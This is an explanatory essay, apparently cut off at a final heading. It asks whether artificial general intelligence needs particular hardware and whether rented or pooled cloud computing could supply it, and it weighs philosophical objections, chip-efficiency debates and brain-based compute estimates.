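# Whether AGI needs a computing substrate and whether cloud computing markets could supply it

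## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Like any AI, it would run on physical machinery, called its substrate. Today's AI runs on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, and developers can rent these chips from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google instead of buying them. Anyone predicting when AGI will arrive therefore has reason to ask what machines it would need and whether someone could get enough of them by renting or pooling existing computers.

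The answer affects how much warning the world would get. A large data centre takes many months to build, and outsiders can see it going up, but they would see much less if a developer rented an existing one. If computing power is all that AGI still lacks, and anyone with enough money can rent it, then AGI could arrive at short notice from a developer nobody was watching. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a sudden arrival in which conventional opinion would still put powerful AI decades away, and researchers would need to have finished the methods for keeping it safe beforehand, with no chance to learn by trial and error.

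In December 2026, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took no more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (a one followed by 26 zeros), and that many took considerably fewer. A day later, backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this threatens several proposals for international agreements on AI, which rely on inspectors watching every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. If training such a model takes so little computation, unwatched chips may soon be enough, or may be already. Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more. That correction is fair, and the figure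 also describes existing models, so the amount of computation AGI would need has to be estimated separately.

### The argument in four premises

The worry is easier to test in pieces:

1. AGI is a physical process that computes.
2. It needs at least some amount of suitable hardware.
3. A market could assemble that amount quickly.
4. Capability would jump once a developer passed that amount.

Together they imply that AGI could arrive suddenly through rented or pooled machines. The list combines ideas from several writers, most of whom were arguing about something else.

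Premise 1 rules out the possibility that general intelligence depends on something no computer can reproduce. If it did, no quantity of rented chips would help. But a brain may compute too, so premise 1 doesn't establish that AGI can run on the digital chips that cloud companies rent out. The argument needs this to be true, and the word "suitable" in premise 2 expresses this requirement.

Markets matter to the argument only if the minimum amount of computing in premise 2 is too large for most people to own but small enough for someone to rent. If a laptop were enough, no one would need a market, and if AGI took more chips than the world has, no market could supply it. The minimum also falls as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

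Premise 3 concerns speed as well as quantity, and who gets served when many buyers want the same chips. *Counting AGIs*, another LessWrong post, argued that a company that builds AGI would have trouble getting computing capacity it had not built itself, because rival firms would be competing for the supply. A commenter disagreed, saying that if only one company had an AGI that could do any remote job as well as a highly skilled person, that company would outbid all of a cloud provider's other customers. This objection is stronger for a company that already has AGI and wants to run more of it than for one still trying to build it, which has to bid with ordinary revenue and investors' money.

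The conclusion is surprising because of premise 4. Without it, more computing brings steadily better models, and each one gives people warning of the next. The premise also assumes that someone already has a working software method for building AGI and lacks only the machines to run it, since more chips could not cause a jump without such a method.

The conclusion needs all four premises, but a reader can accept some and reject others. Someone who accepts the first three and rejects the fourth would expect AGI to emerge on rented machines after a series of slightly weaker systems that gave people warning. If they instead believed in the jump but doubted the market, they would expect AGI to emerge in a giant purpose-built data centre, whose construction would give warning. Because all four premises must hold, the conclusion can be much less likely than any one of them. A forecaster who gives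 each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 66%. Lowering the last two to 50% reduces that to about 20%. These percentages are only illustrative, and they cover a single route to AGI. A software discovery could still produce it suddenly with no market involved.

### Where the parts come from

The idea behind premise 3 is decades older than the cloud companies. In a 1961 lecture at MIT, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that computing might one day become a public utility, like the telephone system. Today's cloud companies sell computing in roughly that way.

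*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an argument that several AI researchers had made in different versions. They argued that chips would keep improving until processing power beyond that of the human brain was cheap, that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), notes that critics usually attack the middle step, since good hardware does not obviously lead to good software. Shulman and Sandberg added the question of what happens if the software comes late. There would then be a "hardware overhang", which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. Premise 4 comes from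 this idea, but it concerns whether more computing would produce the AI in the first place, not how many copies of a finished AI could run at once.

Pooling came into the discussion of large AI models around 2020. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) proposed a way for thousands of volunteers to train one large model on their home computers over the internet. Ryabinin and Gusev wanted to widen access to research, because most researchers could not afford the machines that the largest models required.

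### Accelerators, training and inference

A current AI model is a neural network, a very long list of adjustable numbers (parameters) with rules for combining them with an input. Running it takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another's results, so a chip can do them at the same time. An ordinary processor (CPU) works quickly through a few streams of varied instructions, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. The *Compute Forecast* supplement to the AI 2027 scenario gives this parallelism as the reason accelerators are far more effective than CPUs for AI. Many accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), which were first made for drawing images. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU.

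Building a large model takes memory and fast connections between chips as well as arithmetic. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The Nvidia H100, an accelerator that analysts use as a yardstick, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would occupy five H100s, which would have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Nvidia puts the H100's link to neighbouring chips at 900 gigabytes per second, tens of thousands of times faster than the 100-megabit-per-second home internet connection that Ryabinin and Gusev assumed for their volunteers. A thousand accelerators in one building may therefore be much better for building a large model than a thousand with the same arithmetic power scattered across a country.

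Training sets the model's parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over a huge body of text. Kaplan describes a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to do tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

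Inference means running a trained model, with its parameters fixed, to answer a question or carry out a task. Requests from different users are independent, so separate machines can handle them without exchanging data. Training is a single job in which every machine needs the latest parameters, so it is much harder to spread across whatever machines are available to rent.

More computing at inference can also make a model more capable. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A system might therefore reach the level of AGI only with a lot of computing at inference, so the "amount" in premise 2 includes the computing needed both to make the system and to run it.

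### Measuring computing

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. A training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it takes, and a chip by how many it can perform per second, written FLOP/s. The two measures are easy to confuse in print, where "FLOPs" usually means the total and "FLOPS" the rate.

Getting from a chip's rate to an amount of work means multiplying by the running time, and then by the fraction of its top speed that the chip reaches in practice. Chips fall short of their peak partly because they spend time waiting for data. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, where one teraFLOPS is 10^12 FLOP/s. A footnote in a datasheet from NVIDIA adds that this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. Without the shortcut the rate is half as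 high, about 989 teraFLOPS, or very nearly 10^15 FLOP/s. One H100 that runs for a day at 30% of that peak does

10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds × 0.30 ≈ 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

At this pace, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 3.9 million H100-days. One chip would need more than 10,000 years. Finishing in 100 days would take about 39,000 chips, or about 29,000 if each ran at 40% of its peak speed.

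A number like this describes one successful run by people who already know what they are doing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that developers spend more of their research computing budget on other work, such as experiments, than on the run that produces the released model. A newcomer who rented only enough computing for the final run would already need to know how to train the model.

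Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but this ratio differs on other chips. Multiplying a fleet's H100-equivalents by 10^15 FLOP/s therefore gives only a rough estimate of its total speed. The unit also doesn't account for memory, the links between chips or the chips' locations.

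### Owning, renting and pooling

A developer can own its machines. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was the only large company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the computing power it used, until SpaceX acquired it. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own huge fleets of machines. Ownership gives the most control, but the owner must first wait for chips, buildings and electricity.

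Frontier developers, who make the most capable models, already commonly rent their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This supports premise 3 as far as quantity goes, but the deal was negotiated between two of the best-known companies in the industry, so it doesn't show that an unknown buyer could quietly rent as much. Smaller amounts also become available, and The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes one current source.

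Pooling combines computers owned by strangers, who may lend them free or for a fee. Its best-known success is Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate the movements of proteins. Ryabinin and Gusev report that in January 2019 its combined speed was about 146,000 teraFLOPS, nearly matching the 148,600 teraFLOPS of Summit, the fastest supercomputer in that year's November ranking. Folding@home could reach this speed because each computer works on its own piece of the problem and contacts the server mainly to submit results. Training a large model by the usual methods requires constant exchange of data, but volunteers' machines communicate slowly and are unreliable. Ryabinin and Gusev expected between 5% and 20% of them to fail at least once a day. They estimate that a hundred thousand desktop computers at $2,500 each have far more raw computing power than a cluster of servers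 for the same $250 million, but conventional training methods cannot use that power efficiently.

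## Deciding what kind of substrate general intelligence needs

The statement that AGI needs a computing substrate can mean three things. The first is that every computation takes place in some physical object, which hardly anyone disputes. The second is that the right computation is enough for intelligence, whatever object carries it out, which philosophers have argued about since the 1960s. The third, held by some engineers, is that AGI lies beyond the limits of real machines. Premise 1 depends mainly on the second claim. But if those engineers are right, premise 1 could be true and still be no use to anyone hoping to rent the machines.

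### The energy needed to erase a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, liked to say that information is physical. Something has to hold every bit (a 0 or a 1), such as an electric charge or a mark on paper, so the laws of physics apply to it. In 1961 Landauer used this idea to work out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 in either case. The memory now has half as many possible states, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T this means heat of at least

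E = kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Landauer's bound is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested it in 2012, using a microscopic glass bead in a laser trap as a one-bit memory. As they erased the bit more slowly, the heat released approached the bound. The bound applies only to erasure, and Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle avoid this heat by never erasing anything.

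Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and does about 10^15 operations a second, which is about 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. Even if every operation erased 100 bits, the minimum would be about 2.4 million times lower.

The bound also applies equally to a pocket calculator and a brain, so we can learn almost nothing about AGI from it. *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, correctly argues that any superintelligence would face the physical limits of computation, but those limits could be far above what AGI needs.

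### Whether the right computation is enough

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job in the mind. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature cry out or pull away. Humans and octopuses have very different nervous systems, but both can be in pain because something in each does this job. If functionalism is right, the material doesn't matter, which philosophers call substrate independence. A computer whose parts did the same jobs would then have the same mental states. Putnam later abandoned the theory, though many philosophers still hold some version of it.

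David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), used a related idea to argue that human-level AI is possible. He reasoned that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, or closely reproduce its workings on a computer. An emulation that behaved like a person would count as AI, so AI will come unless something prevents it. The argument works even if emulation is just one possible route, so developers would not have to copy a brain.

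Since AGI means the ability to do intellectual work, a forecaster can rely on a weaker assumption than functionalism. Someone may believe that no chip will ever feel pain and still accept that a chip can write software or draft a contract.

This matters for the best-known objection, which John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for answering questions written in Chinese, a language he did not know. He looked up the symbols that people passed in and copied out the ones the rulebook prescribed. His answers were as good as a native speaker's, yet he understood none of them. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. Critics reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still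 not understand a word.

A forecaster can leave that dispute open, because Searle grants from the start that the answers are good. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, even though, as Searle also pointed out, a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. Most intellectual work is like calculation in this respect, because its product is information.

Roger Penrose's objection is more threatening, because he argued that people can do things no computer can. *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) starts from Gödel's theorem. Gödel showed how to write a true statement G that cannot be proved by a given set of formal rules, as long as the rules are consistent and rich enough for arithmetic. Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true, so no set of rules captures what the mathematician is doing. He suspected that the brain uses some quantum process that physicists don't yet understand.

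The usual reply is that the mathematician can see that G is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent. Without that knowledge, the mathematician can prove only that if the rules are consistent, then G is true, and this statement also follows from the rules. Putnam made this point in 1960 against an earlier version of the argument. Nobody can list the rules their own brain follows, let alone show that those rules are consistent, and human mathematicians make mistakes. An AGI that made mistakes equally often would still be an AGI. If Penrose were right, engineers might one day build a device that used the same physics as the brain, but cloud companies would not have such devices to rent out.

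### Landgrebe and Smith on modelling the mind

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that nobody can ever obtain an adequate mathematical model of human intelligence. A computer would need such a model because it runs algorithms, which implement mathematical models. They reason that people and their surroundings are complex systems, which keep evolving and exchanging energy and never settle into a fixed set of possible states. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, and say their argument does not concern hardware or speed.

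Their technical argument rests on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps playing will win about as often as they lose, so their wealth is typically multiplied by √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95 a round, a loss of about 5%. Over many rounds, almost every player goes broke even though the average across players rises.

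Machine learning relies on a similar regularity, because its usual guarantees hold only if future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people keep encountering situations outside any distribution that developers could have sampled, so good results in training do not guarantee good performance later.

Landgrebe and Smith also answer arguments like Chalmers's. The physicist David Deutsch conjectured in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that even if he is right, someone would have to supply the equations and starting state for the roughly 10^26 interacting particles in a brain, and for its environment. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a particular brain particle by particle, but AGI doesn't require such a copy.

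The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport replied to an earlier version of Landgrebe and Smith's argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He separates emulation, which follows the same procedure as the original, from simulation, which only has to get the same results. Landgrebe and Smith assume that human-level intelligence requires a software emulation of the human "neurocognitive system", but most AI researchers want only the results. Human abilities also vary, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within that range. Rapaport compares the demand for exact prediction to asking a self-driving car never to crash, when human drivers crash too. He adds that Landgrebe and Smith rule out only the kinds of mathematical model known today. In his view, this makes AGI at most practically impossible with current methods, not logically impossible.

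That last concession is a large one for a forecast, because a logically possible model would be of little use to a developer if nobody could build it for a century. A better reason to doubt Landgrebe and Smith is their own statement that the brain responds well to non-ergodic situations without preparation. A brain is a finite object with a finite past, so unpredictable surroundings cannot by themselves prevent a physical system from coping. Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why a trained machine could never do what a brain does.

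Landgrebe and Smith distrust much of the relevant evidence from current models. They cite a February 2026 OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had often failed. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems and found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. But Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that flawed tests do not prove that models lack the ability being tested, and that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to keep out leaked answers.

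New research problems are a tougher test of AI than old exam questions. In *dlab Open Source Week*, Tim Dettmers (2026) describes asking an AI agent to choose a bioinformatics problem on which researchers had published within the previous four weeks. In about two hours, the agent developed a better heuristic (a fast, approximate method) than any in the literature and found faults in the data that everyone uses to evaluate the problem. Although it did not beat the best results overall, its performance is hard to reconcile with the view that models fail outside their training material.

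### Dettmers's case that hardware will run out

Dettmers has his own doubts about AGI, which concern hardware. He works on running AI models efficiently, at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he complains that people who predict AGI treat computing as an abstract idea and forget that it happens in machines.

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory, combine them and put the results back. Smaller transistors have made the combining very efficient. Fetching has improved much less because, by his account, the resources it takes grow with the square of the distance. His example is caches, the small stores of memory on the chip. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest one but are slower because they are further from the part that does the arithmetic. Memory now fills almost all of a chip's area. He writes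 that engineers could easily put 10 exaflops (10^19 FLOP/s, or roughly 10,000 H100s) on one chip, but the memory could not supply numbers fast enough.

Dettmers argues that GPUs stopped giving much more performance for the money around 2018. Since then, chip makers have made improvements that each help only once. They built circuits for multiplying matrices, put faster memory beside the processor, and shortened the numbers from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. He thinks going below 4 bits would improve either memory use or arithmetic efficiency but worsen the other. He expected the remaining gains, from arranging chips better in racks and data centres, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

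This matters because Dettmers sees that in many fields, steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. If each equal step in capability needs ten times as much computing as the one before, for example, then three steps need a thousand times as much. While chips were also improving exponentially, developers could take each step for roughly the same money. Without those improvements, the cost of each step grows exponentially, and Dettmers concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He also didn't expect better software designs to help much, because he considers the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current models, close to the physical optimum.

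In the part of the essay about robots, Dettmers counts physical work as part of AGI and argues that data from the physical world cost too much to collect. This argument would not rule out an AI that did only intellectual work.

Dettmers's essay gives no estimate of how much computing AGI would take, so it does not show that slower progress would stop short of AGI. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a forum post, treats the brain's own computation as an upper bound, which would at least make the requirement finite. Dettmers also compares chips with brains, which in his view cannot grow because a pregnant woman could not get enough energy from food to support a larger one. That limit does not apply to a data centre, which can be supplied with more electricity.

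### Fu's reply and the record of 2026

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the AI cloud company Together AI, answered Dettmers within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argued that developers waste most of their existing hardware's capacity. Training runs for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 often reach only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and inference is often below 10%. He also called current models "a lagging indicator" because they had been trained on older chips and the newest clusters, with more than 100,000 GPUs, were barely in use.

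Going from 20% to 40% would double the useful work from the same chips, and even perfect use would bring only a fivefold gain in training. That helps, but it happens only once, like the features on Dettmers's list. Some of the shortfall is time spent waiting for data, so Fu's low percentages partly measure the problem Dettmers described. Dettmers and Fu disagree about how much of the lost time better software can recover. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic than Fu's percentages alone would justify. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that designing the model, the software and the chip together can turn many twofold gains into a hundredfold one, which would take between six and seven doublings.

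The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) brought Dettmers and Fu together in January. They still disagreed about hardware, but both considered AI agents already very useful. Dettmers thought agents should write more than 90% of code and text.

Some evidence supports Dettmers on chips and giant training runs. Anderson (2026), in *The Reticle Limit*, a post on a personal blog, calculates that the hardware in a new generation of AI chips, sold as 30 times better than the last, is only 47% better. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI built a huge supercomputer to train a successor to GPT-4, but the resulting model "wasn't very good". OpenAI withdrew it from the public in July 2025.

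Data centre construction has not slowed, however. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts under construction and expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. It was less sure about 2028 because of a freeze on permits in Texas. New hardware also allows larger models. Nesov predicted in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that, around the end of 2026, Google's TPUv7 chips would allow models ten times larger than existing ones.

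So the one-year version of Dettmers's forecast looks wrong, at least as a claim about how much computing developers can add. The two-year version runs to December 2027 and remains open. We can't tell from construction figures whether the extra computing will improve models as much as it used to.

A bigger problem for the forecast is that models improved a great deal in 2026 by other means. One sign is that, by Kaplan's account, most of that year's Claude models took a modest amount of computing to train. In September Dettmers himself wrote that agents had cut a year's research work to weeks or even days. His laboratory had also got good results from a model with 1.5 bits per parameter, well below the 4 bits at which he had expected the easy gains to end. At that size the 550 billion parameters of DeepSeek V4.1 fill about 103 gigabytes, and he reports that it runs on a MacBook with 128 gigabytes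 of memory. This shows how much people can gain while the chips stay the same. It doesn't contradict his view of the chips, since saving memory may still make the arithmetic somewhat less efficient.

None of this settles whether AGI will happen, and people disagree about what would count as AGI. Nvidia's chief executive has declared its arrival twice in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The economist Basil Halperin, who had just spent three hours supervising a model as it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, told Fortune (2026) in September that AI was still well short of a stricter standard, the versatility of a well-educated adult.

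### Whether anyone could find the program by learning

Even if a program for general intelligence exists and the hardware could run it, developers would still have to find it, which they now try to do by training on data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue mathematically that this cannot work. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, and they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent.

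Her task is to find a program of limited length that behaves in a roughly human way. For a situation s, let B_s be the set of things a person might do and B the set of all possible behaviours. The program's answer A(s) only has to fall within B_s slightly more often than a random guess would:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here n is the length of the description of the situation, and the margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, though not too fast. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that even this is intractable (NP-hard). Most experts believe that no method can solve every case of such a problem without the time needed growing extremely fast as n grows. They prove it by showing that a fast way of doing Ingenia's task would also solve another problem that mathematicians already know is hard. That problem is to decide, from sample questions with yes-or-no answers, whether some short program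 predicts all the answers or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a flaw in how this result is applied. Ingenia's task is described as learning from data on human behaviour, but the proof allows data from any source that a fast program could imitate, including sources designed to be unlearnable, such as a cipher. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. With a change of labels, it would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Human behaviour has a lot of structure, and a learning method that suits that structure may succeed where a general one fails. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is infeasible.

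The essayist Gwern Branwen had already answered the broader argument that the steep difficulty of many problems would keep AI weak. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that such results usually describe the worst case. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, for instance, yet people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities and come within 0.05% of the best possible route for 1.9 million. Accepting approximate answers doesn't get around the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues, which already allows very rough ones. The point about worst cases does apply to their theorem, and it agrees with Guerzhoy's.

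Humans are also a counterexample of a sort. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes a common assumption in cognitive science that people can only have abilities their limited brains can carry out in a realistic time. Children also acquire adult abilities within about twenty years, so learning to think like a person is feasible from at least one starting point. That starting point is a brain that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape, so this doesn't prove that engineers can find a good one too.

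### What premise 1 needs

For premise 1 to hold, some program must be able to do people's intellectual work about as well as people do. The program does not have to copy a brain, be conscious or avoid every mistake. For rented machines to matter, ordinary digital chips must also be able to run the program at a useful speed, and developers must have a practical way to find it. Of the objections above, only Penrose's would call for a different kind of machine. If Landgrebe and Smith or van Rooij and colleagues were right, developers would lack the program, however much hardware they rented. Dettmers's objection depends on how much computing AGI takes.

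Premise 1 seems about 95% likely to be true, and perhaps 90% likely if it must also be true that digital chips are enough and that there is a practical way to find the program. Both figures are judgements, and the second is less certain. It should fall if models keep failing, however much training they receive, on newly written problems that people can solve.

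## Estimating how much computing AGI would take

Premise 2 is that AGI needs some suitable hardware. Hardly anyone would deny this, so the important question is how much it needs. Some researchers have estimated the amount by comparing computers with brains, and others by extrapolating from existing models. Their estimates range from a few hundred chips to more than anyone could ever build.

### The speed of a human brain

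In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many operations a second would be enough to do any intellectual task a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

His main method is to count the brain's signals. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

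The number of FLOP per signal is the weakest input, because nobody knows how much of the chemistry inside a neuron matters for thinking. Carlsmith therefore also used Landauer's bound to estimate a ceiling. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and at body temperature erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do the equivalent of more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith found this argument persuasive but not conclusive. He gave less weight to another method, which takes the computing AI needs to roughly imitate one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain.

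He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

One H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, but it would probably not have enough memory. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses would fill 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connections in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

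These figures are for running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition model that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

### A lifetime of learning

People also have to learn, so a natural estimate of the training cost is the computing a brain does while growing up. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, which gives

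10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 s ≈ 10^24 FLOP.

About 390 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. With Carlsmith's full range for the brain's speed, the computing needed for AGI could be anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

Developers passed 10^24 FLOP, the central figure for a human lifetime, years ago. Our World in Data, using estimates from Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 900 times that figure. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people may look back on Astra as the start of the AGI era. Even if he is right, a forecaster using the lifetime figure would have expected AGI several years earlier.

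One explanation is that the lifetime estimate leaves out the computation that went into evolving a baby's brain, whereas a language model starts with random parameters.

Brains also learn from much less text. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in 30 years, while developers train the largest models on many trillions. But a brain learns with a much larger network, which has at least several hundred times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters (175 billion).

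We can work out what a network of the brain's size would cost to train by today's methods. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the most economical amount of text was about 20 tokens per parameter. For 10^14 parameters this gives

6 × 10^14 × (20 × 10^14) ≈ 10^30 FLOP,

a million times the lifetime estimate. The calculation treats a synapse as equivalent to a parameter, which is doubtful. Still, it suggests why a thousand lifetimes' worth of computing might not be enough: developers do not know how to make a machine learn as much from as little experience as a person does.

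### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, combined several comparisons of this kind to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In a draft report, she gave each comparison, or "anchor", a weight to estimate how much computing it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020.

Cotra gave the human lifetime, the lowest anchor, a weight of only 5%, and gave most of the weight to estimates for training a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. These estimates depend heavily on how long the network must work before it gets feedback on how well it did. Feedback on a next-word prediction is immediate, but a business plan may take months to succeed or fail. If each lesson takes a thousand times as much computing, so does training, and a network that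 needed 10^30 FLOP to train on quick tasks would need 10^33 on slower ones. The weakest step in the estimate was the assumption about how much slow feedback AGI would need, which nobody knew.

Her highest anchor, evolution, was the total computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of life, which she estimated at about 10^41 FLOP. Over a billion years, that averages about 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s for all the animals alive at any moment, most of which had brains about the size of a nematode worm's. The anchor could be too low because it leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment. It could also be far too high, because evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, as an engineer would.

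Cotra's median estimate of the computing required was roughly 10^35 FLOP. She expected better methods to halve that requirement every two to three years and chips to get cheaper, so she estimated that transformative AI would arrive around 2050.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, challenged the median in 2021 with a thought experiment. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* imagines that computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that by 2020 OpenAI uses 10^35 FLOP to train a model instead of GPT-3's 10^23. Kokotajlo described five projects that would then be possible. One was a text, audio and video model with 10^17 parameters that could write and call its own subprograms. Another was a search for brain designs that work. A detailed model of a neuron needs about 1.2 million FLOP/s, so a whole brain needs about 10^17 FLOP/s and a simulated year takes about 10^25 FLOP.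 With 10^35 FLOP, researchers could run 100,000 generations of 100,000 such brains for a year each.

Kokotajlo put the chance that something in this world would be transformative at 90%, while Cotra's median implied 50%. He admitted that his case rested on intuition. It was useful because it made people say what they thought would still be missing. He estimated that anyone who put the chance at 80% should move Cotra's forecast about ten years earlier.

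### Yudkowsky's objection and the later revisions

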